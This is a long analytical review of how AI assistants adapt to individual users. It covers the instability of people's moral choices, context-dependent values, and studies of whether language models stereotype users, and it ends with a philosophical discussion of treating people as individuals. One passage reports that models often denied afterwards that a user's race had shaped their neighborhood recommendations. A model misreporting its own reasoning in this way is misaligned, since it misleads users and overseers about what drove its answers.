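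The best-known experiment of this kind has had mixed results. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, asked 128 bank employees to toss a coin ten times in private and paid them for each win they reported. Employees who had first answered questions about their job reported winning 58.2% of the time, and those who had answered unrelated questions reported 51.6%. With about 64 people in each group, this gap is at most 2.4 times its standard error, so the evidence was not overwhelming. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) ran the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty.

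The original result may still be right about the bank it came from, since norms differ between banks. But a system that infers from a user's mention of their job that they are now "speaking as a banker", and changes its model of their values, would be relying on an effect that may be absent or even reversed.

### The same moral choice, asked again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured noise more directly by repeating identical questions. Participants read about two patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They did this 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled.

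On three easy pairs, the 52 people in the analysis gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three hard pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, and only five people never changed an answer. This measure makes inconsistent people look more consistent than they are, because someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would still give their more frequent answer 59% of the time on average.

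People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the changes. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even if a person's values stay the same, since someone whose scores for two patients always differ by 1.8 picks the higher-scoring patient 86% of the time.

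Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models of two sessions from the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, only about six points more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between a person's sessions comes from the models, because 60 choices aren't enough to learn a rule exactly. When the researchers simulated somebody who always followed one fixed rule, the session models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, nine points more than for real people. The comparison between people also used all of each person's sessions, which makes those models more accurate than models of a single session. If both comparisons had used single sessions, the gap between them would probably have been wider.

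In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study of the same kind, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time. If their values were drifting, models from sessions further apart should agree less. Agreement did fall as the gap between sessions grew, but the rank correlation was only −0.12, so drift explains little of the inconsistency within two weeks.

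Keswani and colleagues also identify a group of 153 people whose answers and fitted models were less stable than most. They report that these people kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature of the patients. However, their measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise. Noisy answers would also produce a different model in each session, even if the person's values stayed the same. Whatever the cause, models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

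The stable people changed too. Over the sessions they relied on fewer features of the patients, perhaps because they got tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, though an AI should follow the change only if it came from thought rather than fatigue.

### General values and concrete situations

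*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares people's general values with their priorities in particular situations. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each person filled in a questionnaire about ten basic values. They then picked realistic questions on topics such as family or law, ranked the values that should guide each answer, and wrote the answers.

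| Topic | Average weight on conformity | Average weight on self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Personal life choices | 0.115 | 0.361 |

The order of the two values reverses between topics, but the figures are averages over people. Participants chose their own topics, so different people may have contributed to each row. And if the topic shifts everyone's values in the same way, a router needs only the prompt to adjust for it, not information about who is asking.

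Yao and colleagues also compared how individuals ranked pairs of values in concrete situations with the order given by their own questionnaires. The two orders matched about 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Questionnaires from people with very different values matched less often, so a person's general profile carries some information, but far too little to determine what they would prioritize in a given case.

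The mismatch does not show that individuals have a separate set of values for each setting. A person whose questionnaire puts self-direction first may follow the general shift towards conformity on legal questions and still care more about self-direction there than most people do. This would count as a failure on the test. A fairer test would start from the average ranking for the topic and adjust it for how the person generally differs from the average. The researchers also selected questions on which several priorities were defensible, and they used a language model to translate people's chosen values into the questionnaire's ten, which adds errors. Because each round used different questions, there is no way to tell how much of the mismatch is noise.

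### Fixed commitments, changing answers

A person's answers can vary even when their commitments don't. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks all the rules that an automated system could follow. Someone thinking about a runaway trolley may want both to save as many people as possible and to save their family. If the choice is between a thousand strangers and their mother, these priorities conflict and the person may have no authoritative answer. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, no priority applies. In both cases, a person forced to choose might pick each option about half the time. A Bradley–Terry model would then give the two options equal scores, even though the person is torn in the first case and indifferent in the second.

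Some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose someone wants two equally needy groups to receive the same number of kidneys. Asked about the same pair of patients ten times, they might alternate between the groups, which would look inconsistent even though they were following one principle. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind at all. They also show that Bradley–Terry and similar models correspond to the special case in which each comparison can be judged alone and all the evidence reduces to one score difference. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

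Interviews suggest that some priorities don't exist before anyone asks about them, although this account assumes they do. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that four participants, while reasoning about a feature of the kidney patients, changed their minds about whether it mattered. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reversed their view on whether a patient's dependents should count. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on such effects. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their stated preferences depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference intervenes in it.

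### Membership weights for each person and setting

A mixed membership model can represent someone who judges as P about work and as Q about family if it lets the weights depend on both the person and the setting. For user u in setting s, the share of group P could be

gᵤₛ = mₛ + aᵤ + bᵤₛ.

The term mₛ is the average share in that setting, aᵤ is the user's general lean towards P, and bᵤₛ is their individual reaction to the setting. (In practice, a developer would add these on a log-odds scale to keep the share between 0 and 1.)

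A system can learn mₛ from many people who each answer once. It needs several answers from the same user to learn aᵤ, and several from that user in each of at least two settings to learn bᵤₛ. Those answers should come from different days, or the system may mistake a bad mood on one afternoon for a reaction to work. Repeating a few questions exactly would show how much the user's answers vary by chance. Narrower settings make all three terms harder to estimate, since ten answers spread over five topics leave only two for each.

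With so little data, chance variation can easily look like an effect of context. In the earlier example, groups P and Q pick answer A 90% and 20% of the time, so consistent users with a half share of each group in both settings pick A 55% of the time. If the system has five answers about work and five about family from each user, about 34% of these consistent users will give at least two more As in one setting than in the other purely by chance. Among users who judge as P about work and as Q about family, 95% will show such a gap.

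If one user in ten switches like this, a system that treats every such gap as real will be wrong about roughly three-quarters of the users it flags. Partially pooling each user's estimate towards most people's reaction to the setting reduces these errors.

None of the studies above estimates how common such users are, although the Europeans who wanted punishment for drug use but rehabilitation for alcoholism suggest that some exist. Estimating this would require asking the same people the same questions in several settings and repeating each one, which is the design behind the table of correlations above.

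### Which version of a person should an AI serve?

Even a perfect model of how a person's values vary would leave open which of those values an AI should follow. Keswani and colleagues ask whether it should follow the person's earlier preference, their later one, some average, or neither. Following the later preference is right if the person has learned something, but wrong if they were tired. Adapting to the setting is reasonable for tone, but a user who stops caring about honesty whenever they discuss sales targets may not want an assistant that does the same.

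One response is to help people think before the system records what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this through conversation. The user names a value, such as respect, and comments on a few examples of an agent's behavior. A language model then predicts which features the user relies on and suggests others that may matter. The user explains why these do or don't matter, and can revise their earlier comments. The next question is about the example on which the system is most uncertain. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to evaluate new examples on the user's behalf.

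In one study, 21 people defined respectful behavior for a simulated apple-picking agent. The reflective system predicted 68% of their judgments, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. These figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50%. In another study, nine people decided what an autonomous vehicle should do in moral dilemmas. The reflective system predicted 65% of their judgments, compared with 53% without the dialogue.

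Reflection was not always the best use of people's time. In the vehicle study, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's choices reached 79% accuracy, and one trained on everybody's choices reached 77%. The reflective system used only six examples from each person. On respect, where people disagreed more, the reflective system used four examples and did better than individual networks trained on 30, which reached 59%.

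These results don't show that the views people reached were more truly their own. Several participants adopted considerations the system had suggested, and everyone judged the test examples after the conversation, so the system was predicting judgments it had helped to form. The dialogue also gave the language model more text about each person, which could raise accuracy even if nobody's thinking had improved. A stronger test would be to ask participants weeks later, without the suggestions, whether they still endorsed what they had said.

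The conversations averaged about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, which is too long for an assistant to hold one before every answer. Boerstler and colleagues observe that wavering between a candy bar and a piece of fruit does little harm, but that a passing mood shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. By the same reasoning, an assistant should ask the user to reflect when the stakes are high and the user's earlier answers conflict. It should point out the conflict before offering its own considerations, so that the user can try to resolve it first.

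## Do AI systems stereotype the users they adapt to?

Stereotyping means applying a group's typical profile to a person regardless of evidence about that person. An assistant that knows only a user's age, job and country has no such evidence, so a guess close to the average for similar people may be the best it can do. That guess becomes a stereotype if the assistant keeps it after the user contradicts it. An assistant can also exaggerate how much a group differs from others. Most experiments measure whether a model's answers change with the user's group, which alone doesn't distinguish these faults from a reasonable guess.

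### Answers close to the group's center

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The models answered 55 of the survey's questions for each person, given either no information about the person, a profile with their age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, or a conversation in which the user asked for career or investment advice.

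The researchers measured agreement as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's own. It can be fairly high with no information about the person, because some questions get high answers from almost everybody. They also calculated a homogenization rate, which is the share of people for whom

‖model's answers − group's center‖ < ‖person's own answers − group's center‖.

The group's center is the median answer to each question among people who share an attribute, such as an age range. The rate is an average over the six attributes. The baseline replaces the model's answers with those of another person from the same group, whose answers were closer to the center about 50% of the time.

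| Model | Agreement, no information | Agreement, profile | Agreement, conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation | Gap between groups, profile (real gap = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28% | 20% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55% | 44% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69% | 47% | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 67% | 52% | 1.77 |
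| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 80% | 40% | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 81% | 32% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83% | 72% | 1.46 |

Profiles raised agreement for five of the seven models, and all five had homogenization rates above 50%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gained accuracy by replacing individuals with group prototypes, and that conversation partly reverses this.

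### What a cautious forecaster would score

The 50% baseline is a poor standard for a forecast. Suppose two groups' average answers differ by half a standard deviation on each of 55 questions, and answers within each group vary independently from question to question, with a variance of 1. The table shows how different forecasts would score.

| Forecast for each person | Average squared error | Homogenization rate | Gap between groups (real gap = 1) |
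|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole population | 1.06 | about 100% | 0 |
| Average of the person's group | 1.00 | 100% | 1 |
| Group average, with the gap between groups doubled | 1.06 | about 100% | 2 |
| Answers of a random member of the group | 2.00 | 50% | 1 |
| Group average, adjusted by evidence that explains a quarter of the variation | 0.75 | about 100% | 1 |
| The person's exact answers | 0 | 0% | 1 |

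Someone who knows only the label should predict the group average, which gives a homogenization rate of 100%. Copying a random member of the group matches the human baseline but doubles the error. Even a forecaster who uses personal evidence well scores about 100%, because partial evidence justifies only a partial move away from the average. We should therefore expect a high rate from a careful forecaster with little evidence. A low rate can mean that the answers are wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate with a profile and also the lowest agreement.

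The researchers also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate. For five models, including GPT-5.1, the real labels gave a significantly higher rate on all six attributes than the shuffled labels did. This shows that the models used the labels, but a forecaster who correctly predicted every group's average would also pass this test.

Zhong and colleagues' best evidence against a cautious reading comes from Qwen2.5-7B. The profile made this model's answers less accurate, yet its homogenization rate was 69%, so better predictions can't explain why it moved towards the center. This shows a model misusing a profile. But the shuffling test was significant for only three of the six attributes in this model, and the result is weak evidence about models whose accuracy improved.

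The gap between groups is more informative than the homogenization rate. A forecaster who knew the true averages would reproduce the real gap. QwQ-32B overstated it by 77%, and DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen2.5 models overstated it by 40% to 46%. Random errors may explain some of this excess, but caution can't. GPT-5.1 understated the gap by 5%, so its homogenization rate of 81% is compatible with reasonable caution.

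GPT-5.1's answers may even have varied too much. Within a group, their standard deviation was 55.4% as large as that of people's real answers. In a well-calibrated forecast, this ratio equals the correlation between forecasts and real answers. The profile would therefore have to explain 0.554² = 31% of the variation within a group, and demographic labels usually explain much less.

### Why conversation lowered the rate

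GPT-5.1's homogenization rate fell from 81% when it was given a profile to 32% when it was given a conversation. Zhong and colleagues suggest that conversation supplies evidence about the individual, which overrides the group prototype. However, GPT-5 had written these conversations from the same demographic profiles, without the people's survey answers, so any further personal detail was invented and couldn't reveal what the real person valued. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's center but not closer to the person, and its agreement with the person fell to 0.557, below the 0.584 it reached with no information.

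The prompts with a profile also included an instruction to tailor the answer to the user's situation, while those with a conversation included an instruction to adopt the user's perspective. Either the instruction or the conversation could have changed the answers.

The researchers also used 80 real conversations from PRISM. With these conversations, three of the four models tested gave answers significantly further from the group's center than they did with a profile. Using real conversations avoids the problem of invented users, but the test measured only distance from the center, not agreement with the person.

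In a small test with GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues added to the profile a few statements that reflected the person's real survey answers, such as skepticism about government. The homogenization rate rose from 81% to 93%, even though such evidence should counteract a stereotype. They suggest that the statements acted as further clues to the person's group. Alternatively, the statements may have removed some random error from the forecasts, which would also bring them closer to the center. Measuring the accuracy of the new answers could distinguish these explanations, since the homogenization rate would rise under either one.

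### An experiment that would separate them

Caution and stereotyping lead to different predictions once the system has evidence about the person. A researcher could give a model some of a person's real answers, ask it to predict others, and then change only the demographic label. The label should matter less as the model sees more answers.

In the earlier example of partial pooling, where the groups averaged 50 and 55 for bluntness, swapping the label should move the forecast by 5 points when the user has given no ratings, 2.5 points after four ratings and 1 point after 16. If the model stereotypes, the swap would move the forecast by about 5 points however many ratings the user has given. If it exaggerates the difference between groups, the swap would move the forecast by more than 5 points before the user has given any ratings. The test should include plenty of people whose views are unusual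 for their group, because for typical members the label and the evidence support similar forecasts.

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) uses a similar design. Models predicted whether a person would agree with a statement, given the person's demographics, some of their other beliefs, both, or neither.

| Topic | Neither | Demographics | Other beliefs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
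| Religion | 50.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| Politics | 50.1% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| Health | 49.0% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 55.9% |
| Entertainment | 50.2% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 51.1% |

Adding demographics to a person's beliefs improved accuracy on most topics, though not on entertainment, so the demographic label was not simply overriding the evidence about the individual. The averages could still hide harm to people with unusual views. Changing a person's label while keeping their beliefs the same would reveal that harm.

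*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models pitched answers to professional questions at different reading levels depending on the user's stated demographics. These differences generally shrank when the user's occupation was also stated, which is a similar sign of caution if occupation is better evidence of what the user knows.

### When users contradict the stereotype

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested what happens when a user's interests conflict with their stated identity. They generated 14,000 conversations with three small language models. In some, the user began by stating their age, gender, race or social class, then spent six rounds discussing food, drinks, hobbies or character traits associated with a different group. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the user's group from the model's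 internal state.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe identified the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations. Gemma 2 9B was more susceptible. For example, when white users discussed stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe identified them as members of the stereotyped group more often than as white. This is much closer to stereotyping than a high homogenization rate is, because the users had already stated their identity.

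But a probe's reading doesn't establish how a model will behave. The probe was trained on short introductions and may partly be responding to words such as "miso soup" rather than to what the model would assume about the user. When users asked directly about their gender or race, the models generally didn't name the stereotyped group. Stereotyping was more apparent in answers to indirect requests, such as for books about people from the user's background. When the conversation contained conflicting interests, the share of Gemma's answers to these requests that mentioned the stereotyped gender was 8 to 26 percentage points higher.

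The researchers could largely correct the internal readings by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the model's internal state. They had less success with users who hadn't stated an identity. Pushing the model towards "no information" made its indirect answers mention the stereotyped group even more often.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented personas and set them six tasks, such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the models' 143,616 claims about the personas into stated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and inventions. Its judgments of whether a claim went beyond the evidence matched a human annotator's 95% of the time.

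| Type of persona | Stereotyped claims | Invented claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

Most of the unsupported claims were inventions rather than stereotypes, so the totals greatly overstate how often the models stereotyped. Results for the neutral and stereotypical personas were also similar, and only those for the counter-stereotypical personas differed clearly. One such persona was a male kindergarten teacher who knitted and lifted 500 pounds. Facts like these seem to have made the models rely less on stereotypes, as a cautious forecaster would.

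Some tasks also invited guesses. When users asked what their home probably looked like, 58% of claims were unsupported, compared with 27% when they asked for a birthday gift. A guess about someone's furniture is harmless if the user asked for one, but it becomes a problem if the assistant stores it as a fact. In a pilot with only two personas, GPT-5.5 recorded that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept this entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The model was instructed to keep old entries unless new messages contradicted them, and the message about the visit arguably did.

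### Recommendations that follow race

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven models about 120,000 simulated requests for university and neighborhood recommendations. Some users stated their race, while others mentioned activities or organizations associated with a racial group or wrote in an associated dialect. The researchers then used government data to find what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's racial group.

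Users' stated race had a large effect, except for White users. Activities and organizations associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little. The models often denied the influence afterwards. The neighborhoods GPT-4o recommended to Black users averaged 35.6% Black residents when it later acknowledged the influence of race and 15.9% when it denied it, compared with 12.5% for users who had revealed no identity.

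These results don't show which recommendations were wrong. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may want to hear about historically Black universities, but one who only mentions volunteering for an organization hasn't asked for that. Kantharuban and colleagues think an assistant should use race only when the user wants it to, and should disclose when it does. They also found that white users received much the same recommendations whether or not they stated their race, so recommendations that leave identity out already suited them better than other users.

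The recommendations were also narrow. The neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities tested. But a good recommender with no other information about its users would also recommend the same few places to all of them, so narrow recommendations are ambiguous in the same way as a high homogenization rate.

An assistant can also treat a user's opinions as a group label. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. ChatGPT then answered other questions in language that matched the corresponding American party, using "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican persona and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic one. The study used only eight questions, but it suggests that a few views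 can lead an assistant to assume a whole political outlook.

### The signal can matter as much as the group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four signals of a user's race: a name, a dialect, past conversations and a stated label. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, choosing questions for which race and gender shouldn't affect the answer. For each request, they measured how much the signal changed the model's response.

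When the same kind of signal identified Black and White users, the changes in answers for the two groups had a correlation of about 0.98. When different signals identified users of the same race, the correlation was only about 0.66. This is partly because any added text can change an answer, whichever group it indicates. Past conversations, for instance, make a prompt longer and introduce new topics.

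The direction of the difference between Black and White users also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one signal favored Black users and another favored White users. A test with a single signal would find a different direction from most signals 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender.

A model may change its answers without inferring the user's group. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 to infer the race of users writing in African American Vernacular English, it never identified them as Black. Yet of the three models, it showed the largest differences between its answers to that dialect and its answers to standard English. It was apparently responding to the wording itself. This can still be unfair to Black users, but teaching the model not to guess race wouldn't fix it.

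Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six signals on seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* and found much higher correlations, between 0.91 and 0.96. They correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated changes in the answers. Answers to the same question resemble each other whatever the signal; for example, a software engineer gets a higher salary recommendation than a cashier under any name.

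Weeber and colleagues reached different conclusions about group differences depending heavily on how the user's group was signaled. They ran 24 comparisons for each signal, covering eight tasks and differences by age, gender and race. A name in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, produced a significant difference in one comparison, real past conversations in nine, and a label stated in the user's own message in 20. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may treat a label in the user's message as a request to take it into account. Tests that use stated labels may therefore overestimate how much an assistant stereotypes people who never mention their group.

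### Personalization on request

If an assistant should use age or gender only when the user asks, it must adapt to that information on request and ignore it otherwise. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept speech on both requirements. For gender, the models that personalized more also tended to stereotype more, and the pattern for age was similar but weaker.

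Stating the speaker's age or gender in text improved personalization and increased stereotyping. Models became 20 percentage points more likely to choose a stereotypical continuation for elderly speakers, and about 5 points more likely for women. Qwen3-Omni recognized elderly voices 88% of the time, but it chose the stereotypical continuation only 53% of the time when it had to rely on the voice, compared with 85% when the text stated the speaker's age. It appeared fairer with voice alone because it did not use the age information it could detect.

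Each question offered a stereotypical continuation, one that reversed the stereotype, and an irrelevant one, so the 85% doesn't mean that the model expected 85% of elderly people to fit the stereotype. If 55% of elderly people fitted a stereotype, a forecaster trying to be right as often as possible would choose the stereotypical continuation every time. Ambilduke and colleagues count an even split between the stereotype and its reverse as unbiased, which makes sense for an assistant that should ignore age but not for one making a forecast.

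The link between personalization and stereotyping is also uncertain, because it rests on only eight models. The gender test was narrow, since models only had to pick the option that matched the speaker's sex, such as a men's razor instead of a women's one. A model that reacts strongly to any mention of gender would do well on this test and badly on the stereotyping test. Users asked for personalization in one test but not the other, so a model that used age and gender only on request could do well on both.

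## When does it wrong a user to be treated as a member of a group?

Suppose 60% of users over 65 prefer simple explanations of technical subjects. Ruth, who is 70, asks an assistant how encryption works, and it gives her a simple answer because of her age. This is a reasonable guess if the assistant has no other information about her, but she has grounds for complaint if she has already mentioned her thirty years as a network engineer. Philosophers disagree about what the complaint is, and some would object to the guess even in the first case.

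### Evidence about the person

Perhaps the assistant's mistake was to ignore what it knew. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes a definition along these lines by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, under which we treat someone as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not, informs how we treat them. An assistant fails this test if it ignores Ruth's career, though it can pass if her age is all it knows about her.

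The definition allows statistics because every prediction about a person relies on general facts. Ruth's career is evidence about the answer she wants only because most network engineers already understand encryption. *Differences that Make a Difference*, a chapter on computational profiling, gives the example of an ambitious young woman who asks an employer not to judge her by her group, since women more often leave jobs to raise children. If the employer looks at her record instead, he still has to compare her with a narrower group, the people who have similar records.

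Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, agrees that relying on general facts is unavoidable but thinks that some evidence has special moral importance. People are individuals in the moral sense because they are autonomous, meaning they can reflect on their desires and shape their own lives. Respecting them as individuals therefore requires giving reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how they have done so. Ruth chose her career but not her age, so her career has this special importance. But Eidelson holds that respect never requires ignoring true and relevant facts, so the assistant may consider her age too.

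It is less clear how Eidelson's argument applies to a system that learns from choices between answers. Picking the shorter of two recipes hardly defines a user's life. Joining a church comes much closer to doing so, as does telling an assistant, after some thought, to stop softening its criticism. A system that weighs evidence only by how well it predicts the next choice could let hundreds of casual clicks outweigh that instruction. Eidelson's argument is a reason to treat the instruction differently from the clicks.

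Beeghly doubts that either approach fully explains why stereotyping is wrong. Someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard breaks Lippert-Rasmussen's rule without wronging anyone, so the rule needs a further explanation of why people deserve more than cups. The rule also excuses too much. Beeghly imagines a man from a closed sect who rides a bus past gay-rights protesters and thinks of them as degenerates. He can't get off the bus to meet them and has never had access to better information, so he has used all the information available to him, yet he still wrongs them. Eidelson's conditions can excuse him too, because he has no evidence about the protesters' lives and may fully accept that they make their own choices.

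Judging people by their group isn't always wrong. A lost child who looks for help from someone in a shop uniform relies on a generalization about shop workers but wrongs no one. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and that even in those cases the objection depends on a deeper wrong, such as disrespect or harm. An assistant that knows only a user's religion and answers with contempt wrongs the user, even though it has ignored no evidence about them.

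Beeghly also considers whether the fault is stubbornness, meaning that a view of someone resists change over time. Partial pooling does well by this standard, because a label counts for less as the user's own ratings accumulate. However, a view can wrong someone before there is time to revise it. In 1965, staff at a Philadelphia lunch counter refused to serve customers who looked gay. The staff wronged those customers even if getting to know them would have changed the staff's minds. Similarly, an AI's first answer to a user can be demeaning even if its later answers are better.

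### When the generalization is true

Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalizations held in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence. Someone who believes that people from the American Midwest are unfriendly, but drops the idea after visiting, held an unwarranted belief but not a stereotype. A person with a stereotype would have overlooked the friendly people or dismissed them as exceptions. Blum thinks even flattering stereotypes are bad, because they hide individuality and variety within the group and make its members seem more different from everyone else than they are.

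On this definition, the estimate that 60% of older users prefer simple explanations is not a stereotype if it is accurate and the assistant gives it up when the evidence changes. Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, argues that the definition shouldn't require stereotypes to be false. Stereotypes usually don't specify "all" or "most", as in "older people want simple explanations". According to one theory she discusses, some such statements are true if the trait is more common inside the group than outside it. If 30% of older users and 15% of younger ones wanted simple explanations, the statement would be true by that standard, although it would be wrong about 70% of older users.

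Beeghly's main example is *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case. American law made it harder for fathers than for mothers to pass citizenship to a child born abroad outside marriage. Justice Kennedy defended the law by arguing that mothers do have a better chance of forming a close relationship with the child, so this was "not a stereotype". Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that a generalization may be true of most people and still be an impermissible stereotype. Beeghly sides with O'Connor because defining stereotypes as false protects accurate generalizations from criticism even when they help keep people in unequal roles. A developer who shows that a demographic label improves accuracy has therefore answered only part of the moral objection.

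Blum, too, thinks that a valid generalization can be misused. When he was writing, Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He argues that a teacher shouldn't treat a Latino student as likely to drop out, but may reasonably watch for early signs of trouble and offer help sooner. Both responses draw on the same statistic, but only the first lowers expectations of the student. An assistant could likewise define a few technical terms because of Ruth's age, but still explain how encryption works.

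### Can a belief wrong someone by itself?

Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, argues that people can wrong others by what they believe about them, apart from what they do. One of her examples is assuming from a customer's race that they will tip badly. The usual explanation of the wrong is that the belief is false or badly reasoned. But Basu points out that racist institutions have shaped the world and therefore the evidence, so a "supposedly rational racist" might hold a belief that the evidence supports. If that belief still wrongs the customer, falsehood and bad reasoning can't fully explain the wrong.

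*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* takes the opposite view, that a belief itself cannot wrong anyone. It separates the belief from everything connected with it. For instance, a waiter who expects a bad tip may give worse service, which would wrong the customer whether or not the belief does. Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* describes a third position, moral encroachment, as the view that a belief needs more evidence if it might wrong someone. On this view, the fact that most women at a firm are administrative assistants might not be enough evidence to believe that a particular woman there probably is one.

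Whether a number inside an AI system counts as a belief is debatable, but a developer still has to decide when the system may act on it. Suppose that acting on a correct guess brings a benefit b and acting on a wrong one does harm c. If the guess has probability p of being right, acting on it is worthwhile when p · b > (1 − p) · c, which means

p > c / (b + c).

If the benefit of a right guess equals the harm of a wrong one, as it might for a guess about whether a user likes bullet points, the guess should be at least 50% likely to be right. If a wrong guess about someone's religion does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%. As calculated earlier, guesses based on a label alone are that reliable only if the groups' averages are at least 2.6 standard deviations apart.

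Like moral encroachment, this rule requires more evidence for sensitive guesses, but it doesn't depend on whether beliefs alone can wrong people. That disagreement matters most for inferences that never affect an answer. If Basu is right and a system's estimates count as beliefs, an assistant could wrong a user by privately estimating their race, even if it never used the estimate. On the opposing view, the user could object only to something else, such as the risk that the estimate leaks.

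### Answers that narrow a person's options

Moreau, a philosopher of law, argues that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals. It can unfairly subordinate them, deny them a basic good, or infringe their "deliberative freedom", which is roughly the freedom to decide how to live without the burden of other people's assumptions about one's traits. By this standard, the stakes depend on what the assistant leaves out. Ruth can easily ask for more detail about encryption, but a student can't apply to a suitable university they never hear about. The earlier experiments showed that a user's stated race can change which universities a model recommends.

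The narrowing can also reinforce itself. Suppose an assistant gives simple answers to older users at random 60% of the time, the same as the share who want them. Users accept 90% of answers of the kind they prefer and 50% of the other kind, because many people don't bother to ask again. They accept a simple answer with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 and a detailed one with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. If the developer retrains the assistant to match the mix of accepted answers, the odds of a simple answer rise by a factor of 0.74/0.66 = 1.12 each round. After 20 rounds, the assistant gives simple answers 94% of the time, although users' preferences haven't changed.

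If preferences do change, the generalization can become self-fulfilling. People who see only simple explanations may never learn the vocabulary they need to ask for more. A later survey could then show that most of them prefer simple answers, and the developer would take this as proof that the assistant had been right. Checking the generalization's accuracy can't reveal this harm, because the assistant's own answers produced the evidence. Showing users both kinds of answer and asking them to choose would prevent the first problem, since 60% would keep choosing the simple one. It would reduce the second only if people saw both kinds often enough to learn from the detailed ones.

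### Blends and groups without names

Mixed membership does better than hard assignment by Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's standards if the system bases the proportions on the user's own choices and keeps updating them. But if it sets the proportions from age alone, a 60/40 blend is still a guess from a label, though a more finely graded one.

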